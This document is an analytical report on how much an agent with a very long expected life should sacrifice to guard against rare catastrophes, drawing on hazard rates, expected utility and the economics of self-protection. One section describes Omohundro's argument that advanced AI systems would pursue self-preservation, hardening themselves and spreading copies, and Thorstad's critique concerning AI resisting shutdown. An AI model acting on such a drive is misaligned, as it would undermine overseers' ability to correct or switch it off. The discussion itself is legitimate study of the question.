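# Precaution against unlikely catastrophes for agents with very long lives

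## The question and the ideas it needs

A catastrophe is a loss that ends an agent or permanently removes almost everything it values. Precaution is any act that gives something up to make a catastrophe less likely or less severe. How much precaution to take is an old question in decision theory and the economics of risk. Most work on it is about people who will be dead within a century whatever they do. The question looks different for an agent that may live for thousands or millions of years.

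Suppose an agent does not age, but accidents and other misfortunes can still kill it, at a rate that gives it an expected life of 100,000 years. Each year it also faces a one-in-a-million chance of an attack that would destroy it. How much should it give up to build a wall against this attack?

A human being could reasonably ignore a danger of one in a million a year, which comes to about one in 12,500 over eighty years. The ageless agent has many more years in which the attack may come, and it also loses more if the attack comes early. Both facts favour the wall, but whether they justify putting nearly everything the agent has into walls depends on some quantities that need to be defined carefully.

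### Hazard rates and long lives

The hazard rate, h, is the probability that an agent is destroyed in a given year if it has survived until then. A human's hazard rate climbs steeply with age. For an agent that does not age, the simplest assumption is that the hazard rate stays constant. The agent then survives one year with probability 1 − h and t years with probability (1 − h)^t, which for small h is almost exactly exp(−ht). Its life expectancy is 1/h years.

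Two hazards bear on the agent with the wall. The background hazard, λ, covers everything except the attack, and a life expectancy of 100,000 years puts it at one in 100,000 a year. The threat hazard, μ, is the attack's one in a million. Hazards from independent causes add up, so the total is 11 in a million, and the true life expectancy is about 90,900 years. A perfect wall would therefore buy some 9,100 years on average. (What those years are worth in comfort or money is a separate matter, the price of safety.)

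Under a constant hazard rate, an agent that has already lived 50,000 years has as long ahead of it, on average, as one that began yesterday. Most agents do not reach the average lifespan, because a few very long lives raise it. With the background hazard alone, half of all agents are gone after about 69,300 years, and only 37% reach the average of 100,000.

Now suppose that an agent survives its other dangers for a million years. If the attack has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, it has about a 63% chance of happening in that time, because the chance of a million years without it is exp(−1), or roughly 0.37. The attack is not certain even though an agent that could survive repeated attacks would suffer one on average, since some histories would contain two or three attacks and many would contain none. The 63% applies to an agent that nothing else can kill. The agent in the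 example has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving its *other* dangers for a million years.

All of this concerns a standing threat, one that recurs every year with some hazard rate. A one-off threat, such as a crisis that could end in war this spring, has a single chance to strike, with probability p. If p is one in a million, it stays one in a million however long the agent would otherwise live. A longer life raises the stakes of both kinds of threat, but it raises the chance of being hit only if the threat is standing. People who reason from "I will live for ages" to "so this will happen to me eventually" have assumed a standing threat, sometimes without noticing.

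They may also have treated a very long life as an endless one. With any constant hazard rate above zero, the probability of survival falls towards zero over time, so an agent that does not age is still mortal. An agent has a chance of living for ever only if its hazard rate is zero or falls towards zero fast enough. If it has even a small chance of this and values every year equally, its expected number of good years is infinite with or without the wall, so the comparison gives no guidance. The agents in this report have long but finite life expectancies.

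The source of the danger also matters. An asteroid's path does not depend on who has prepared for it, but an opponent can find a way around a defence or take its construction as a sign of hostile plans. μ is then no longer fixed, because it depends on the precautions taken.

### Who such agents might be

No known agent has a life expectancy of 100,000 years, but the literature describes several kinds of candidate. *Self-Preservation and Information*, Lane's paper on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, supposes that an advanced society would free its members from ageing. Individuals could then live as long as they wished, except for sudden events that destroy vital organs, which are the background hazard. Lane also treats a civilisation as a single agent, despite its internal divisions and disputes, if it can respond to its surroundings as one entity. By the same test, corporations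 and governments are agents, and an artificial general intelligence would be one too.

States fit the description less neatly. They do not age biologically, and their planners do buy protection against events that may never come. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) extends the economics of protection to countries that pursue their own security. But citizens may survive the conquest of their state with most of what they value intact, in which case the end of the state is less than a catastrophe for them. For artificial agents, it is hard to decide what counts as the end. If a program has a dozen copies running, the destruction of one machine may be a minor loss.

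### Expected utility

To compare a certain loss with an uncertain one, an agent needs a rule for weighing outcomes by their probabilities. The standard rule is to maximize expected utility. The agent gives each outcome a number, its utility, that represents how good the agent considers it. For each option, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then chooses the option with the largest sum.

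To treat the wall as a gamble, suppose for simplicity that the attack is a one-off threat with a probability of one in a thousand, and that utility is the number of good years ahead: 100,000 if the agent survives and zero if it does not. Without the wall, expected utility is 0.999 × 100,000, or 99,900. The wall would halve the danger, but the agent counts the labour and lost comfort as equal to losing 30 good years. Expected utility with the wall is then 0.9995 × 99,970, or about 99,920, so the agent should build it. If the labour and lost comfort were equal to losing 60 good years, expected utility with the wall would be about 99,890, and the agent should not build it. The break-even point is almost exactly 50 years, because reducing the chance of losing 100,000 years by one in two thousand saves an average of 50 years.

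An agent may value each extra year less than the one before. If its utility is the square root of its good years, for example, it will sacrifice up to about 100 years for the same wall. The last few years of a very long life add little to its utility, so it gives them up more readily to keep the rest.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the usual defence of maximising expected utility, which comes from the foundations of microeconomics. An agent that does not behave as if it follows this rule can lose resources without gaining anything it values. His example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so keeps driving in circles. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, doubts that this kind of pressure will make every capable agent maximise expected utility. He still uses the rule, as an assumption about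 what counts as choosing well among means to an end. The rule places no limit on what an agent may value, so it suits a subject whose agents might be people, governments or less familiar kinds of agent.

### Making the loss less likely, or smaller

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker split protective spending into self-protection, which lowers the probability of a loss, and self-insurance, which lowers its size. A wall that keeps attackers out is self-protection. A stocked second home far away is self-insurance because it doesn't make an attack less likely but reduces how much the owner would lose.

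Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*, surveys what economists have done with the first idea over fifty years. In the standard model an agent with wealth w spends an amount e on protection. A loss of size L then occurs with probability p(e), which falls as e rises, usually with diminishing returns (the first metre of wall does more than the tenth). The agent chooses e to maximise

p(e) × u(w − e − L) + (1 − p(e)) × u(w − e),

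where u is the utility of the wealth that remains. The agent pays e in both cases. If the burglar gets in despite the alarm, the owner has lost the silver *and* the price of the alarm.

Because of that double payment, a more risk-averse agent does not always buy more self-protection, a result Peter counts among the classical puzzles of the field. Spending on protection makes the worst outcome less likely but also worse, so an agent who dreads that outcome may be reluctant to spend. The puzzle mostly disappears when the loss ends the agent. The first term becomes a constant, the utility of non-existence, and the spending lowers the agent's utility only if it survives. Peter describes a model of the same form for an everyday case, a client who pays a lawyer only if the lawyer wins.

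Two other points in Peter's survey also apply to walls. Self-protection often means paying now to reduce a later danger, which economists have modeled using two periods. The delay between paying and benefiting is short for a homeowner but may be immense for an agent with 100,000 years left to live. Peter also doesn't count a measure as self-protection if it lowers the chance of a large loss but raises the chance of small losses by more. Under this definition, a guard force that stops invasions but stages frequent minor coups doesn't count as self-protection.

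Ordinary people can also buy insurance from someone else. According to Healthcare Economist's summary, Ehrlich and Becker expected such insurance to discourage self-protection when the insurer cannot observe how careful the customer is, because a payout narrows the gap between good luck and bad. A payout does nothing for the agent itself if the loss ends the agent, so insurance against such a loss neither tempts the agent to be careless nor helps it. An agent that fears its own end therefore has to rely on its own precautions, such as walls and second homes.

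### Why almost any agent would want some protection

So far the agent has valued its own future years for their own sake, but it need not. According to a well-known argument, nearly any goal gives an agent a reason to stay in existence, even if the agent places no value on existence itself.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the argument about artificial agents in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He holds that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them, and that self-protection is one of these. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. The robot can't win games once it is unplugged, so futures in which that happens score very low by its own measure, and a robot that maximises expected utility will act to prevent them. The argument does not require the robot to fear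 death or to have chess as its goal.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) later described what the drive would lead such systems to do. They would harden themselves physically and guard against intrusion, which is self-protection in Ehrlich and Becker's sense. They would also store their data redundantly and spread copies of themselves over distant places, because damage tends to be local. This is self-insurance, because losing any one copy is less of a catastrophe when many exist. Omohundro adds that each copy would usually still try to preserve itself, since it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's.

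Lane applies the same reasoning to extraterrestrial civilisations. He concedes that humans can know nothing about such a civilisation's ultimate goals, but argues that it must survive to pursue them, whatever they are. He thinks it would look out for natural threats, as humans have begun to do with asteroids, and would worry most about other civilisations.

The argument is good but easy to overstate. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) challenges it premise by premise, focusing on whether artificial agents would resist being switched off. Even if survival helps with *some* goal an agent has, the agent may have other goals that conflict with survival. For example, an artificial agent might care about what humans prefer, and humans might prefer to switch it off. We cannot infer that an agent will try to survive, all things considered, until we know which goals it has and how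 heavily each weighs. The same applies to people, some of whom die for their countries. Goals with an end date are another exception. An agent that wants one bridge finished by next summer gains nothing from a wall that will stand for millennia.

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the general idea. He finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, and he counts survival as a form of power because a dead agent has no power. But he also proves that ranking an agent's options by how much power they give sometimes requires knowing something about its final goals, so in many situations the general tendency yields no prediction.

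Even where the argument succeeds, it only gives the agent a reason to prefer more safety to less, other things equal. It doesn't settle how much safety to choose when safety takes resources away from other goals. A chess robot that spent every hour reinforcing its casing, for example, would be very durable but would win no games. Lane avoids this difficulty by assumption. He thinks a civilisation's ultimate goals are unlikely to affect humans unless they expressly involve less advanced civilisations, so he leaves them out and considers only survival and the gathering of resources, chiefly information. That is a fair simplification for predicting where an alien probe might be, but a poor basis for deciding how much to devote to safety, since it removes most of the other things the civilisation might have wanted to do with its resources. He also observes that human societies have typically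 made very large sacrifices when their existence was at stake, which is true, but they may have sacrificed more than was justified.

Omohundro supplies the missing half with what he calls the resource balance principle. A rational system divides its resources so that the last unit given to each part of itself adds the same expected utility. If one more unit would do more good in defence than in chess, the robot should shift resources to defence, and in the opposite case it should shift them to chess. The agent with the wall should therefore keep building until the next stone adds no more expected utility than the best other use of the same labour. That point depends on how much danger the stone removes and how much future the agent has to protect.

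## What a longer life adds to the value of safety

How much future an agent has to protect depends on how long it can expect to live and on how it values the years. Suppose it enjoys the same welfare, u, in every year of its life, on a scale where zero marks a year no better than not existing. A year that lies t years ahead counts for less than the present one. The agent may be dead by then, which the hazard rates λ and μ cover, and it may care less about later welfare merely because it comes later, at a yearly rate δ, its pure time preference. Together these cut the weight of that year to exp(−(δ + λ + μ)t). The sum δ + λ + μ is the effective discount rate, and adding up all the years gives the value of the future:

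V = u/(δ + λ + μ).

If δ is zero, V is simply yearly welfare times life expectancy.

Now let a perfect wall remove the attack for good, and let it cost the agent a fraction x of its welfare in every year from then on. With the wall, the future is worth (1 − x)u/(δ + λ). The agent breaks even if this equals the value of its future without the wall, which happens when

x = μ/(δ + λ + μ).

A perfect wall is therefore worth at most the threat's share of the effective discount rate. A wall that stops half of the attacks is worth half as much. A one-off threat has probability p of destroying all of V, so removing it is worth at most p × V.

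The table applies both results to three agents, with δ at zero and a threat of one in a million.

| Life expectancy from other dangers | Largest share of yearly welfare worth giving up to remove the standing threat | Average lifetime gained by removing it | Most that removing the one-off threat is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 0.005% | 22 hours | 26 minutes of life |
| 100,000 years | 9% | 9,100 years | 36 days of life |
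| 10 million years | 91% | 9.1 million years | 10 years of life |

Each year of a standing threat amounts to a fresh one-off threat. The 50-year agent should therefore give up at most 26 minutes' worth of welfare *every year* to be rid of the standing one, and the 100,000-year agent at most 33 days' worth. (It is 33 and not 36 because the attack itself shortens the life that it endangers.)

The 91% is the largest share of its welfare that the agent should give up for the wall. If the wall requires only 2%, the agent should give up 2%. The maximum is so high because the attack is by far the greatest danger this agent faces. The agent lives 909,000 years on average without the wall and 10 million with it. If it gives up the full 91%, it lives eleven times as long with an eleventh of the welfare per year. This is an even trade if the value of a life is the sum of the value of its years. Someone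 who prefers the shorter, better life rejects that assumption.

The choice of δ matters even more. At a pure time preference of 1% a year, both long-lived agents would give up at most about 0.01% of yearly welfare, so the amount depends heavily on whether an agent has any reason to discount at all.

### Why the other dangers matter

The attack is no more likely in the bottom row of the table than in the top one, but the agent there faces less risk from other causes of death. The demographer Nathan Keyfitz (1977) made the same point about human diseases. The benefit of eliminating a cause of death depends on how long the people it would have killed go on to live before something else kills them. Ending tuberculosis lengthened life appreciably, and ending deaths in childbirth lengthened it more. Heart disease kills older people on average, so many of those a cure would save have less time left.

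Chang (2002), in *A Theory of Health Investment under Competing Mortality Risks*, analyzed the case where every cause of death has a constant hazard rate. Cutting one cause's hazard by a small percentage raises life expectancy by that percentage times the cause's share of the total hazard. With δ at zero, this share is also the fraction that caps the price of the wall. Chang inferred that a campaign against a single disease will achieve little at first in a country with many diseases, unless that disease is unusually deadly.

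Safety measures can therefore raise one another's value. A perfect wall is worth up to 9% of yearly welfare to the 100,000-year agent. If better medicine and fewer accidents removed nine-tenths of the agent's background hazard, the same wall would be worth up to 50%, even though the attack would be no more likely.

Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999) applied this idea to public health in *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks*. Governments and international organisations usually judge a programme against one disease by its effect on that disease. Dow and his co-authors argued that this may miss much of the benefit. Parents whose child is safe from measles have more reason to protect the child from other dangers, so deaths from other causes should fall too.

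Their evidence came from the United Nations' Expanded Programme on Immunization. *Disease Complementarities and the Evaluation of Public Health Interventions*, an early version of the work, used data on vaccination against tetanus in newborns. A later version, *Health investment complementarities under competing risks* (Dow, Philipson and colleagues, 1997), reported spillovers to causes of death that were linked to the vaccine only through behaviour. Because a tetanus vaccine does not act on other diseases, these spillovers suggest that families changed what they did, although a vaccination visit can also bring other care. The evidence still supports the view that people respond to the whole set of dangers they face.

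The 1997 version drew a stronger conclusion, that people will spend so as to equalise their risks from different causes. It argued that because a person can die only once, effort spent on anything but the most immediate danger is wasted. This would be right if everyone knew their dates of death. Someone certain to die of cancer at 70, for example, gains nothing from avoiding a heart attack due at 80.

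Chang accepted the argument for that case but showed that it fails when the length of life is uncertain. Something other than the attack would usually kill the 100,000-year agent first, but the attack still shortens its life by about 9,100 years on average. It would be a mistake to ignore the smaller danger until the larger one was equally small.

The agent should compare how much extra life the next unit of spending buys against each danger. Chang gives a convenient special case, in which every hazard is constant over time and doubling the spending on it halves it. The agent should then divide its safety budget in proportion to the hazards that remain after the spending. If the attack makes up a tenth of the remaining danger, it gets a tenth of the budget. The remaining hazards need not be equal. If the same spending would leave one hazard a hundred times as large as another, the larger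 one should get ten times the money, and it will still be ten times as large afterwards.

Safety measures do not always reinforce one another. Each takes resources away from the comforts that make a long life pleasant. Chang found that precautions reinforce one another only if the gain in longevity from combining them outweighs the agent's reluctance to give up more comfort. Otherwise, a cheaper wall may lead the agent to spend less on medicine.

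Under the share formula, each danger the agent removes makes removing the next one worth more. When only one danger is left and δ is zero, that danger's share is 100%. The agent should then accept any cut in yearly welfare short of 100% to remove it, because even a small amount of welfare every year forever adds up to more than the welfare in any finite life.

### Whether twice the life is worth twice as much

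Few people seem to want immortality enough to accept an even chance of immediate death. The economist Bryan Caplan (2018) imagined a fair coin flip that would make you healthy and immortal on heads and kill you at once on tails. Flipping gives you an infinite expected number of years, yet Caplan suspected that almost nobody would do it, and he admitted to shuddering at the idea himself. His readers disagreed. A 25-year-old said she would easily take the deal. Another reader compared it to transplant surgery, which is frightening but desperately sought by people with failing organs. David Henderson, also an economist, said he would flip at 90, or maybe at 85.

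The puzzle arises even without infinite values, which several readers fairly objected make the arithmetic meaningless. Suppose you have 50 years left, and a coin flip gives you 100,000 years on heads and kills you immediately on tails. If the value of a life is proportional to its length, you should flip the coin at even odds. You should also flip it if the chance of dying is 99.9%, since one chance in a thousand of 100,000 years is worth 100 years. The share formula also assumes that the value of a life is proportional to its length.

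For someone who refuses even the fair coin purely because of how they value the years, 100,000 years are worth less than twice as much as 50. With 100,000 years ahead of them, they should therefore give up less than twice as much as the 50-year agent to remove a one-off threat. This assumes they give up something other than their own years, such as effort taken from a cause they care about. If value were proportional to years, they would give up 2,000 times as much.

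Some replies to Caplan tried to explain refusal by treating death as infinitely bad. As one reader answered, people accept the risk of driving across the country to see their families at Christmas, which no one who thought death infinitely bad would do. Other replies raised worries about the offer itself. Immortality might mean floating in space after the stars have burnt out, or being hunted by governments that want the secret, and if the coin came up tails, there might be no one to look after the family. These are sensible reasons to refuse, but they have little bearing on whether good later years are worth less than good earlier ones. The refusals are therefore weak evidence that the value of added years falls steeply.

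Still, some decline in the value of added years is plausible, and its effect depends on what the agent gives up for safety. Suppose the value of a life is the square root of its length. A life of 100,000 years is then worth about 45 times as much as one of 50 years, so the long-lived agent should give up about 45 times as much effort or pleasure to remove the same threat, provided the worth of that effort or pleasure doesn't depend on lifespan. But if it gives up years from the end of its life, the square root roughly doubles the amount it should give up, as it did for the wall that halved a one-off threat. It should give up as many as 73 days to remove the one-in-a-million threat, compared with 36 if value were proportional to length.

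A ceiling on the value of life has a more drastic effect. Suppose that value levels off so that the first 1,000 years supply 63% of the most a life could be worth, the next 1,000 supply 63% of the remainder, and so on. This is mathematically the same as a pure time preference of 0.1% a year. The 100,000-year agent and the 10-million-year agent should then both give up at most about 0.1% of yearly welfare for the wall, which removes nearly all the difference that their long lives made.

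Such a ceiling probably makes more sense for some agents than for others. A person might run out of things worth doing, or might forget enough to enjoy them again. There is less reason to think that a civilisation's later years matter less than its earlier ones, since new members live through them for the first time.

### Whether survival itself has diminishing value

Another challenge is that, under expected utility, an extra percentage point of survival is worth the same to a patient with a 5% chance of surviving as to one with a 95% chance. Córdoba and Ripoll (2013), in *Beyond Expected Utility in the Economics of Health and Longevity*, find this implausible because people usually value a good more when they have less of it.

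They also point out that a person who maximises expected utility should not mind whether bad news comes early or late if the timing doesn't affect what they do or consume in the meantime. Yet many people at risk of Huntington's disease, which is incurable, choose not to be tested for it. Some say they fear losing hope, or living as a patient before they are ill.

Córdoba and Ripoll propose recursive utility instead, a family of models that economists developed largely for financial questions. The agent values its life one step at a time, combining what it has now with the value of what comes next. Its attitude to life-and-death gambles can therefore differ from its attitude to changes in consumption over time. In the version they favour, the weight on the next period depends on the probability of surviving to it, raised to a power a less than one. If a is one half, raising survival from 5%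 to 6% adds about four times as much weight as raising it from 95% to 96%.

The share formula still holds with the power a, as long as the agent measures welfare on the scale that the model uses. The power reduces the value of the last bit of safety to an agent facing a threat of one in a million, which is already about as safe as anyone could be. But it also applies to the risks of every later year, so the agent discounts its distant future less for the chance that it won't live to see it, and has more to protect. With constant hazards, δ = 0 and 0 < a < 1, the future is worth u/(a(λ + μ)). The wall changes μ but not a, so a cancels out when the agent compares its future with and without the wall.

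The choice of model matters when people's lives differ in length. Córdoba and Ripoll set theirs to match an American value of a statistical life of $4.5 million, which is the sum that a large group would together pay to remove a danger expected to kill one of its members. In their model, the value for 2005 is $26,000 in Zimbabwe and $7.4 million in Luxembourg. Relative to yearly income, however, it is higher in Zimbabwe, at 153 times income, than in Luxembourg, at 105 times. They consider this a strength of the model because surveys of the evidence suggest that poorer people value their lives more highly relative to their income. The model produces this pattern because long life is scarcer in poor countries.

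### What a long-lived agent can afford

So far the agent has given up welfare to build its wall. Real walls take labour and materials, and a longer life changes how much an agent can spare.

Chang's model shows this for someone who lives on a fixed stock of wealth. With no interest and no time preference, the best plan is to spend the same amount each year. A longer life leaves less to spend in each year, so doubling life expectancy less than doubles the value of the life. How much the wall is worth depends on how quickly the welfare gained from extra spending within a year declines. If a year's welfare is the square root of that year's spending, the agent should pay at most 9% of its wealth for the wall when its other dangers would leave it 100,000 years to live, and 91% when they would leave it 10 million, the same shares as before. If welfare is nearly proportional to spending, such as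 spending raised to the power 0.8, the shares fall to 2.4% and 45%, because the agent gains little from spreading the same stock over more years.

The original formula fits many other long-lived agents better. A state or a civilisation keeps producing as long as it exists, so extra years bring extra resources.

In the standard economic model, people with longer to live will pay more for a given reduction in their risk of dying. Murphy and Topel used this model in *The Value of Health and Longevity* to put a dollar value on a century of American health gains. But Bauer, Lakdawalla and Reif (2018) showed in *Mortality Risk, Insurance, and the Value of Life* that the reverse can happen, which at first seems to refute the whole argument. They calculated that a 70-year-old who loses nearly seven years of life expectancy when her health collapses values her statistical life at $3.0 million, up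 from $2.4 million when she was healthy.

Her savings explain this. The standard model assumes that people have turned all their wealth into annuities, contracts that pay an income for as long as the holder lives, but most people have not. A retiree without an annuity has to guess how long her money must last, and she spends more of it early to avoid dying with money in the bank. When she learns that she has less time, she spends even faster, and an extra dollar then adds less to her welfare. The amount she will pay for survival equals the value of her remaining life divided by the value of an extra dollar. The illness lowers both, and if it lowers the value of the dollar by a larger proportion, she will pay more to survive.

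Bauer and his co-authors found that this holds under a wide range of the assumptions economists usually make about preferences. They calculated that treatment for a lethal condition such as cancer can be worth up to five times as much as prevention that adds the same number of years. A later version, *Health Risk and the Value of Life* (Bauer, Lakdawalla and Reif, 2023), estimated that sick adults would pay more than twice as much as healthy ones to reduce their risk of dying, for each quality-adjusted year of life gained.

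The shorter life still contains less welfare than the longer one, but the sick woman pays more because her money has fewer years to cover. An agent with 100,000 years ahead has far more years to cover. If it lives on savings and cannot buy an annuity, then centuries from now it may need the money it spends on a wall today. It may therefore pay less for safety than its stake in the future would suggest, and an observer who judged that stake by the payment would underestimate it.

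### Whether fear of risk is a reason to build

Having more to lose may make a long-lived agent more averse to risk, but that won't necessarily lead it to build higher walls. In *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*, Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984) showed that more risk-averse agents invest more in self-insurance, such as a second home, but not necessarily in self-protection, such as a wall. This is because an agent whose protection fails suffers the loss after having already paid for the protection.

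Peter gives an example in which only this double payment matters. An agent has 200 and faces a 65% chance of losing 100. By spending 30, it can cut that chance to 35%. Paying changes neither its average final wealth, which is 135, nor the variance, but it lowers the worst outcome from 100 to 70. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth values the unprotected gamble the same as a certain 127.5 and the protected one the same as a certain 124.6, so it should not buy the protection.

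The agents that refuse protection in this example are what economists call prudent, or averse to downside risk. They especially dislike facing uncertainty when they are already badly off. Protection makes bad outcomes rarer but leaves the agent poorer when they happen, so prudence counts against it even though risk aversion can favour it.

Which motive is stronger depends on how likely the loss is. Bruno Jullien, Bernard Salanié and François Salanié found in 1999 that a more risk-averse agent buys more protection than a less risk-averse one if the less risk-averse agent, after choosing its own protection, faces a loss probability below a certain threshold. Peter warns that this threshold depends on both agents' preferences, so one cannot look it up in advance or assume that a one-in-a-million threat falls below it. Other economists have shown that no expected-utility maximiser is more cautious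 than another in every situation, because each would buy more of some means of protection than the other would.

These results concern losses that leave the agent alive but poorer. When the loss is death, failed protection cannot make the worst outcome any worse, so the more risk-averse of two agents will buy more protection if both give death a utility of zero. For example, an agent whose utility is the square root of its wealth will pay up to twice as much for a small reduction in a small risk of death as an agent whose utility is proportional to its wealth. Giving up a little wealth takes a smaller share of the first agent's utility, while death would still take all of it. Chang reached a similar conclusion for people facing several causes of death, provided that their precautions reinforce one another strongly enough. By contrast, a state that would survive a lost war would have to bear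 both the defeat and the cost of the defences that failed, so aversion to risk may give it no reason to build more of them.

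## Discount rates and other dangers

The effective discount rate combines the hazard rates, λ and μ, with pure time preference, δ. A 1% yearly chance of death and a 1% pure time preference shrink the value of the future by the same amount. But an agent can check its hazard rates against evidence, whereas δ is an attitude the agent may or may not have good reason to hold.

Economists standardly add the risk of death to the rate of time preference to get a discount rate. Bommier (2007), in *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models*, traces the practice to Yaari's *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965). Time preference can be left out, as in *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, where only the survival probabilities reduce the value of later enjoyment.

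In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005), Dasgupta and Maskin illustrate discounting for danger with a blackbird that waits by a bush for raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may strip the bush first. If the crows have a 5% chance of arriving each day, berries that will ripen in ten days are worth about 60% as much as ripe berries now, even to a perfectly patient bird.

### What 1% a year does

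The 100,000-year agent's limit for the wall was 9% of yearly welfare because the threat is one part in 11 of its total hazard. Adding a pure time preference of 1%, or 10,000 in a million, makes the threat only one part in 10,011 of the effective discount rate, and the limit falls to about 0.01%.

| Pure time preference per year | Limit for the 50-year agent | Limit for the 100,000-year agent | Limit for the 10-million-year agent |
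|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005% | 9% | 91% |
| 0.001% | 0.005% | 4.8% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.003% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

At a discount rate of 1%, even an agent that nothing else could kill should give up no more than one part in 10,001. The next 460 years hold 99% of the value of its future, so it makes little difference whether the agent then lives another thousand years or another million.

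Even a pure time preference of 0.001% roughly halves the limit for the 100,000-year agent and cuts the 10-million-year agent's limit from 91% to 9%. A rate that small is surely too low for any experiment on human patience to detect.

### Reasons to care less about later welfare

People behave impatiently. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future at about 33% a year on average, though the estimates varied enormously. Models of whole economies typically use about 5%. Even at that rate, the 100,000-year agent's limit would be 0.002%.

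These figures describe behaviour, which has several causes. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, imagine a stranger who offers you $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million, but if the same amounts were offered 365 and 366 days from now, many of them would wait the extra day. They may take the million today because they doubt that the stranger will come back, even if they care about tomorrow's welfare as much as today's.

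Bommier explains impatience without δ. Suppose a person adds up the welfare of a whole life, counting every year equally, and then values the total with diminishing returns. This person especially dreads a life that is both short and bleak. Because they might die young, they enjoy things early and look impatient. Bommier proves that, for any one pattern of mortality, this theory can approximate Yaari's model with a positive time preference as closely as one likes. We therefore cannot tell from how people save and spend over a normal lifespan whether they have a pure time preference.

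The two theories make different predictions when lifespans change. A person with a pure time preference of 1% would keep it after they stopped ageing. Impatience that came from the risk of dying young would mostly disappear if the value of a life rose with the square root of its length, but not if that value levelled off at a ceiling.

A single agent might also discount its future because it will change. A person who is 50,000 years old may remember nothing of their first century and share none of its projects. It isn't obvious that the young person must care about that older self as much as about themselves next year. This reason for discounting depends on change, so it does not apply to an agent whose memories and aims stay fixed.

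It also doesn't support a rate that continues for ever. Suppose the 100,000-year agent gives full weight to its first 500 years and one-tenth weight to every year after that. Its limit for the wall falls only from 9.1% to 8.7%, because its sacrifices in distant years get the same reduced weight as the benefits. For a one-off threat, where it makes the sacrifice today, the limit falls much further, from 36 days to about four. A constant rate of 1% a year affects the limit for the wall far more, because the weight of later years keeps shrinking.

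Over a succession of generations, later benefits go to other people. Brody and Hughston (2018) argue in *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest* that a planner therefore cannot treat a distant benefit as a delayed personal one, and has to act as a trustee for the future. They describe a school of thought, going back to Frank Ramsey in 1928 and including Nicholas Stern in 2007, that allows little or no pure time preference between generations. On this view, a planner should discount only for the chance that a calamity will prevent the benefit.

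*The discount rate is not zero*, a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates that if welfare is discounted between generations at a constant 1% a year, a million people living 1,500 years from now count for about a third as much as one person today.

Defenders of discounting often worry that without it the living would have to sacrifice too much. Brody and Hughston concede that it is too much to ask people to live in austerity for the sake of posterity. The worry is reasonable, but a discount rate is a poor answer to it. At 1% a year, people born in 400 years count for only 37% as much as people born in 300 years, although both are equally strangers to us. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, observed that almost nobody feels this way about distant events. A direct limit on how much each generation must give up would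 address the worry without ranking later people by their dates of birth.

### When the agent does not know its hazard rate

So far the agent has known how dangerous its world is. Suppose instead that its hazard rate is equally likely to be 1% a year or one in a million a year, and it does not know which. Its life expectancy is 100 years in the first case and a million years in the second, so its overall life expectancy is the average of the two, about 500,000 years. Averaging the hazard rates instead would give about 0.5% a year, and wrongly imply a life expectancy of 200 years.

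The agent should also revise its estimate of the hazard as it survives.

| Years survived | Chance of surviving that long | Chance, given survival, that the world is the dangerous one | Hazard rate the agent should then expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 1 in 200 a year |
| 100 | 68% | 27% | 1 in 370 a year |
| 500 | 50% | 0.7% | 1 in 14,700 a year |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.005% | 1 in 690,000 a year |

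At the start, the agent should discount later years at a lower yearly rate than earlier ones, even though the hazard does not fall in either world. A year matters to the agent only if it survives until then. Nearly everyone in the dangerous world dies within a few centuries, so an agent that has lasted 1,000 years is almost certainly in the safe one.

Weitzman proved the general result for interest rates, and the same mathematics applies to hazards. An economist who doesn't know which interest rate will prevail should average a future dollar's present value under each rate, weighting each rate by its probability. Each rate's weight in discounting is therefore its probability multiplied by its discount factor. Over time, compound interest makes the weights on higher rates negligible compared with the weight on the lowest, so the far future should be discounted at close to the lowest rate,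 even if that rate was improbable to begin with.

Sozou, in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (1998), applied this kind of reasoning to hazards. A known, constant hazard leads to a constant discount rate, but an uncertain one can lead to a rate that falls with delay. Fedus and colleagues set out his main example, in which an agent considers any hazard above zero possible but higher ones less likely, following an exponential distribution with mean k. Its chance of surviving t years is then 1/(1 + kt), and its discount rate after t years is k/(1 + kt). If k is 0.5% a year, the agent has a one-in-six chance of surviving 1,000 years, compared with less than 1% if it knew its hazard was 0.5%.

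That curve gives an infinite life expectancy, because the agent thinks its hazard might be arbitrarily close to zero. To get a usable answer, the agent has to decide how low its hazard could be, and the answer may depend almost entirely on that decision.

Uncertainty of this sort can make walls much more valuable. Suppose the background hazard is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, while the attack is a separate threat of one in a million. An agent that used the average background hazard would give up at most 0.02% of yearly welfare for the wall. An agent that averaged the lifespans instead would give up to 50%, because nearly all the expected years lie in the safe world, where the attack is half of the total danger. If the agent pays that much and its world turns out to be dangerous, it will have given up half its welfare for about a century and gained almost nothing. This loss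 carries little weight in the calculation because a century is short compared with the time the wall would be expected to add in the safe world.

People sometimes take falling discount rates as a sign of irrationality. Someone might plan in February to do an unpleasant job on 1 April, because waiting until 15 April would make it worse, and then put it off when April comes. Dasgupta and Maskin explain such reversals by uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. They point out that an uncertain hazard doesn't explain them, because the longer the agent goes without disaster, the lower its estimate of the hazard and the more patient it becomes, which gives it even more reason to keep to its plan.

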